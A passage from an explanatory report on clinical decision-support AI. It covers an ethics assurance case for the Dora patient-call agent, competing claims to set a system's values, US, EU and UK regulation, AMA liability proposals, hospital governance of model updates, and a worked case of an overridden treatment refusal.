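Letting experts describe problems in their own words first is sensible, since people often disagree about which principle a problem falls under. The method's weakness is that it finds only the problems experts can imagine, and only observation can show how often those problems occur. The Copenhagen assessment was also not fully independent. Zicari and colleagues call it a self-assessment carried out jointly with the tool's main stakeholder, and the researcher who led the work on the tool co-wrote the paper.

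### Building an ethics assurance case

A hospital that has scenario scores, a silent trial and an expert inspection still has to decide whether together they justify using the system. An assurance case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, which divides one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety.

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) builds an ethics assurance case for Dora, an automated agent that telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about symptoms, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Dora does more of the work itself than most decision-support systems, but an assurance case for those systems would take the same form.

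The main claim is that using Dora for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, is ethically acceptable. Kaas and colleagues take this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably object. The claim rests directly on justice, which they call "first amongst equals". The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy must be fairly shared among patients, clinicians, hospitals and the developer. The other three principles supply the lists of benefits, risks and limits. Under a fifth principle, transparency, the team must state its assumptions and produce evidence for them.

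| Claim | Some of the support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dora benefits the people it affects | 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment | Clinicians may not gain from the time saved |
| It causes no unjustified harm | It flagged 94% of the patients an ophthalmologist would have flagged, and cleared 86% of those he would have cleared | Clinicians left with only difficult cases may burn out |
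| It does not unduly limit autonomy | Patients can end the call | Patients consent only by staying on the line, and individual clinicians are not asked |
| Benefits, risks and limits are fairly shared | Shorter waits may help even patients who cannot use Dora | People who speak little English or dislike the telephone may get worse care |

If a group bears only risks, Kaas and colleagues treat that as a reason not to use the system at all, even when most patients have good results. They found no clear example of such a group with Dora, provided that its limits on autonomy are acceptable, which they left open. They then looked for changes that would make the use of Dora fairer, such as letting patients choose a call from a person.

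The evidence for the third claim is thin, which is probably typical, because counting appointments is much easier than finding out whether someone felt free to refuse. For software that advises on refusals, a hospital could ask patients afterwards whether they had understood the risk and felt pressured, then compare the answers from patients of clinicians with and without the system. It could also check whether the treatment matched what each patient had said mattered to them, a measure already proposed for value-flexible systems.

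The Dora case is an interim result from four workshops. Three of its six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Kaas and colleagues list patient representatives and frontline clinicians among the people they still had to include. Their absence seriously limits the claim that nobody could reasonably object, because they are the people most likely to object.

The workshops exposed a problem that accuracy figures don't measure. A clinician may be blamed if Dora misses a complication, even though hospitals decide to use it and individual clinicians have little say. Kaas and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who is held responsible for a system she barely controls. They recommend that hospitals and regulators state explicitly who is responsible for the consequences of using Dora.

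## Who sets the specification, and who answers for it?

Developers, hospitals, the medical profession, regulators, and patients or the public could each claim the right to choose the values in a clinical decision-support system. As of December 2026, the main laws on medical software in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not assign that choice to any of them.

### Competing claims to authority

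Developers already have most of the power. They write a language model's standing instructions, and they can compare its failures across many hospitals. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) applies the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" to medicine. The choice of training data and screen design steers what doctors notice and do, so it already works as a kind of medical regulation. But developers aren't entitled to use this power as they like. A company that sells to 500 hospitals would impose one view of when to press a patient on all of them, and no patient or doctor chose that company to decide.

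Hospitals know their own patients and what their clinics can offer. Penda's staff could set sensible warning levels for AI Consult because they knew which tests their clinics could do. But a hospital also has its own interests, and if it fears a lawsuit over a preventable death, it may prefer software that presses every patient who refuses treatment. Two hospitals in the same city could also treat the same refusal differently.

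The medical profession bases its claim on expertise. In its 2025 position on federal AI policy, the American Medical Association (AMA) calls clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid, fits the standard of care, and supports the relationship between patient and physician. This is more convincing for validity than for values. Knowing how often an infection kills gives a doctor no special insight into whether a patient should accept that risk, and the physicians in VALUEPRISM were closely divided on many dilemmas. The AMA itself wants patients to help shape federal policy.

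Regulators can compel everyone to follow the same rule, and they answer to elected governments. But they are experts in safety and effectiveness, and have much less experience with refusals or end-of-life choices. A government could also use this power to impose its own position on a contested question, such as assisted dying, in every consultation.

Patients have the strongest claim over decisions about their own care because they live with the results. That claim is harder to extend to the public as a whole. A majority of voters has no more right than a majority of physicians to decide for a patient with an unusual religious belief, who is the patient most in need of protection in the refusal case.

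These claims conflict less if each party decides a different part of the specification. Legislatures and courts can set the limits, such as a competent adult's right to refuse treatment. Clinicians, ethicists and patient representatives can write the rules within those limits, and the patient can decide matters that affect only her. The hospital should probably approve the final version, because it decides whether to switch the system on.

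### The US test for exempt software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
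- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a clinician without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA treats software that advises patients directly as a medical device. It treats software for urgent decisions the same way, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The FDA also says that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

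Two of the FDA's examples resemble the refusal case. In one, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A single recommendation would normally break the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. In the other, software detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts the clinician, which makes it a device. A hospital could therefore use both kinds of software for the same patient, with the FDA enforcing the device rules only for the sepsis alert.

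The FDA leaves developers to judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). That judgment can involve an ethical choice. Only the antibiotic would cure the religious patient's infection, but she may lawfully go without it. A developer who considered only medical effectiveness would show only the antibiotic and could still expect leniency from the FDA.

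Neither the exemption nor the FDA's definition of a device depends on an ethical specification. The guidance mentions patient preferences as one input to a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, but not how software should weigh them. It is unclear whether the four conditions apply to software that only advises on whether to accept a refusal, because that advice is arguably about consent rather than treatment.

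US anti-discrimination law comes closer to setting an ethical requirement. According to an AMA summary, a federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The rule might cover software that questions the capacity of every patient with a psychiatric diagnosis, but it would not cover software that puts too much pressure on everyone equally.

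### The European rules and their new dates

In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess all but the lowest-risk devices before they go on sale. An AI device that needs this assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Most AI decision-support products will therefore have to comply with both laws.

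The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices have until August 2028. Emergency triage may be an exception because the Act also lists it among its stand-alone uses, so a tool like DAISY might have to meet the earlier date if sold in the EU.

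Once the duties apply, developers will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act requires them to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a developer would probably have to consider whether its software might lead clinicians to override valid refusals, and reduce that risk. Of the laws considered here, the Act comes closest to requiring an ethical specification, but it does not require developers to write down what the software should advise when a patient validly refuses treatment.

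Even these duties may shrink, because the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit parts of the Act where device law already has similar requirements. Taylor Wessing also describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

### The British rules

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, under 2002 regulations. As in the United States, the developer must show that the product is safe and performs as intended, and there is no separate test of its values.

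In England, the National Health Service (NHS) adds a clinical-safety standard, DCB0129, for manufacturers of health software, whether or not it is a medical device. The manufacturer must appoint a registered clinician as Clinical Safety Officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case, a kind of assurance case. A companion standard, DCB0160, sets similar duties for the hospital that installs the software.

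The hazard log would be a good place for part of an ethical specification. DCB0129's definition of harm includes psychological trauma, so a safety officer could list "advises treating a competent patient against her will" as a hazard, then cite the rule and the test scenarios that guard against it. The standard does not require this entry, and a manufacturer that thought only about wrong doses and missed diagnoses might leave it out.

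### The AMA's framework and the liability sink

The AMA announced a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that physicians cannot be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they don't control much of how it is developed and used. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's legal costs, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

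The AMA was more specific in November, when it called for new federal and state laws. As Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes the proposals, they would divide responsibility as follows:

- **Clinicians:** Physicians who use a tool as intended would not be liable if it injures a patient.
- **Developers:** AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
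- **Institutions:** Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

*AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, in Nashville Medical News, reports an earlier AMA policy that whoever mandates the use of AI must bear all the liability, and that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for the systems' failures.

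In 2024, Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues made an argument similar to the AMA's, that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. Just as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip, a clinician may absorb the legal liability for a system she did not design and cannot fully inspect. Because the software only gives advice, the final decision is legally hers. If she follows wrong advice, the injured patient will naturally bring a claim against her or her employer.

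In an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, for example, Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The FDA's fourth condition may strengthen this defence. A developer can avoid device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for each recommendation, then cite the same feature in court as proof that the clinician was in charge.

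Aiersilan describes a double exposure, in which a physician could be liable both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. Aiersilan proposes treating the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit. But such a unit cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so a court would still have to divide the damages among the people and companies behind it. Aiersilan's more practical suggestion is that hospitals should formally protect clinicians who override flawed advice.

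The AMA's remedy has problems too. The association represents the doctors its proposal would protect, and a doctor with no liability for following the software would have less reason to check its advice. The words "as intended" could also make the protection almost useless. Most decision-support software is intended for a clinician who reviews the advice and uses her own judgement. If she accepted advice she should have doubted, the developer could argue that she had not used the product as intended.

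Physicians disagree about how much responsibility to give up. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and wanted laws requiring developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do. Holding physicians responsible seems fair if the disclosure is good enough. A doctor can reasonably answer for ignoring a patient's clear explanation, but not for a change to the model that nobody told her about.

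### How hospitals govern these tools

Hospitals usually give the decision to a committee of clinicians, managers, lawyers and technical staff. The committee examines the developer's evidence, may test the tool on local patients, and decides which departments can use it. The AMA publishes an eight-step toolkit for setting up this kind of governance. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes steps from executive accountability through policy and vendor evaluation to oversight. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* adds that hospitals should set rules for staff training and for permitted and prohibited uses.

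These steps determine who approves a tool, but a committee could complete them without deciding what the tool should advise when a patient refuses treatment. A committee reviewing this kind of software should include an ethicist and at least one patient representative, and should ask for the ethical specification along with the accuracy figures.

Responsibility for monitoring after installation is harder to assign. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each side has a point, since the developer can see patterns across hospitals, but only the hospital can find out whether a patient felt pressured. If neither collects that information, complaints may be the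 only warning of a problem.

Updates are the weakest point in the arrangement. Somebody has to edit a written rule to change it, but a developer can replace a language model overnight while the hospital's specification stays the same. No law on medical software sets out in detail who inside a hospital may approve each kind of change. The following division would be sensible:

| Change | Who approves it | Check before use |
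|---|---|---|
| Wording of an alert | The department's lead clinician | Several users read it for clarity and pressure |
| A rule or threshold | The committee, including the ethicist and patient representative | Conflict check and all the refusal scenarios |
| The model's standing instructions | The same committee | All the refusal scenarios, with repeated runs |
| A new version of the model | The same committee, after notice from the developer | Repeated runs and a short silent trial |

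A senior clinician on duty should also be able to switch the advice off at once, without waiting for the committee to meet.

The law can make it risky for hospitals and developers to correct a system. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the developer's legal duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that products of a type already on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A developer that discovered a bad rule about refusals might therefore hesitate to fix it if the fix could trigger a full assessment. It is not settled whether rewriting a model's instructions counts as a significant change. The FDA handles this better for regulated devices, because it can authorise a developer's plan for future changes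 in advance.

### An overridden refusal

Suppose the religious patient in the refusal case has explained her belief clearly, and the hospital's specification requires the system to advise recording her refusal. Overnight, the developer installs a new version of the model, which wrongly treats a note that "God will decide" as a sign of confusion. The system now advises that her capacity is in doubt and that the doctor should treat her in her best interests. A junior doctor who found her calm and lucid follows the advice and gives her the antibiotic through a drip while she objects, and she recovers fully.

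The developer, the hospital and the doctor all contributed. The developer changed the model without warning, the hospital had no procedure for retesting it, and the doctor trusted the screen over her own observation. The table shows how each might have to answer for this.

| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Claim for battery or malpractice; state medical board | Claim under national medical law; national disciplinary body | Claim for battery or negligence; General Medical Council |
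| Hospital | Liable for its employees, possibly for poor oversight | Usually liable for its staff; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Liable for its employees; duties under DCB0160 |
| Developer | Product claim is uncertain, and the contract may shift the cost | Product law covers software, but only for some kinds of harm | Product claim is uncertain; duties under DCB0129 |

The doctor risks liability everywhere, because treating a competent adult against her will is generally unlawful, whatever a computer advised. English law protects a doctor who takes reasonable steps to assess capacity and reasonably believes that the patient lacks it. An alert that contradicted the doctor's own observations would probably not be enough to secure that protection.

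In England, the NHS hospital would normally pay any compensation for a mistake by a doctor it employs. Many American doctors are not employees of the hospital where they work, so an American hospital might argue that the mistake was hers alone. The AMA's proposal would change this if the hospital had required her to use the software, but it is not law.

The patient's recovery makes it hard to hold the developer liable. A new EU product liability directive, due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require the patient to prove negligence. But it compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, and a woman cured against her will may have suffered none of these. British product liability law has the same gap, and it may not cover software supplied on its own,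 though this is unclear.

Even a successful claim may bring little money. In 2002 an English court found that a hospital had unlawfully kept a competent, paralysed woman on a ventilator against her wishes, and awarded her £100 in damages. Such small awards give hospitals and developers little financial reason to prevent ethical failures that cause no physical injury.

Regulators might never learn of the case either. EU device law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious deteriorations in health, but this patient got better. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk duties apply, an overridden refusal might count as a serious incident, though no court has decided this yet.

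Proving who was at fault would be another obstacle. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, warns that patients may struggle to get information about an AI product's inner workings or to prove that it caused a bad outcome. He adds that the parties may blame one another and their contracts may already have shifted the liability. Here, the parties could answer most of the factual questions from a log of the model's version, the notes it received and its exact advice. The hospital should require such a log in its contract, along with notice of every update.

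How a court would treat the ethical specification is also unsettled. The patient's lawyer could use it to show that the hospital knew the right response and failed to check that the system still gave it. A hospital with no specification would leave less evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing one. Legislatures could reduce this incentive by letting hospitals cite a specification as evidence of reasonable care if the hospitals had retested the system after each update.
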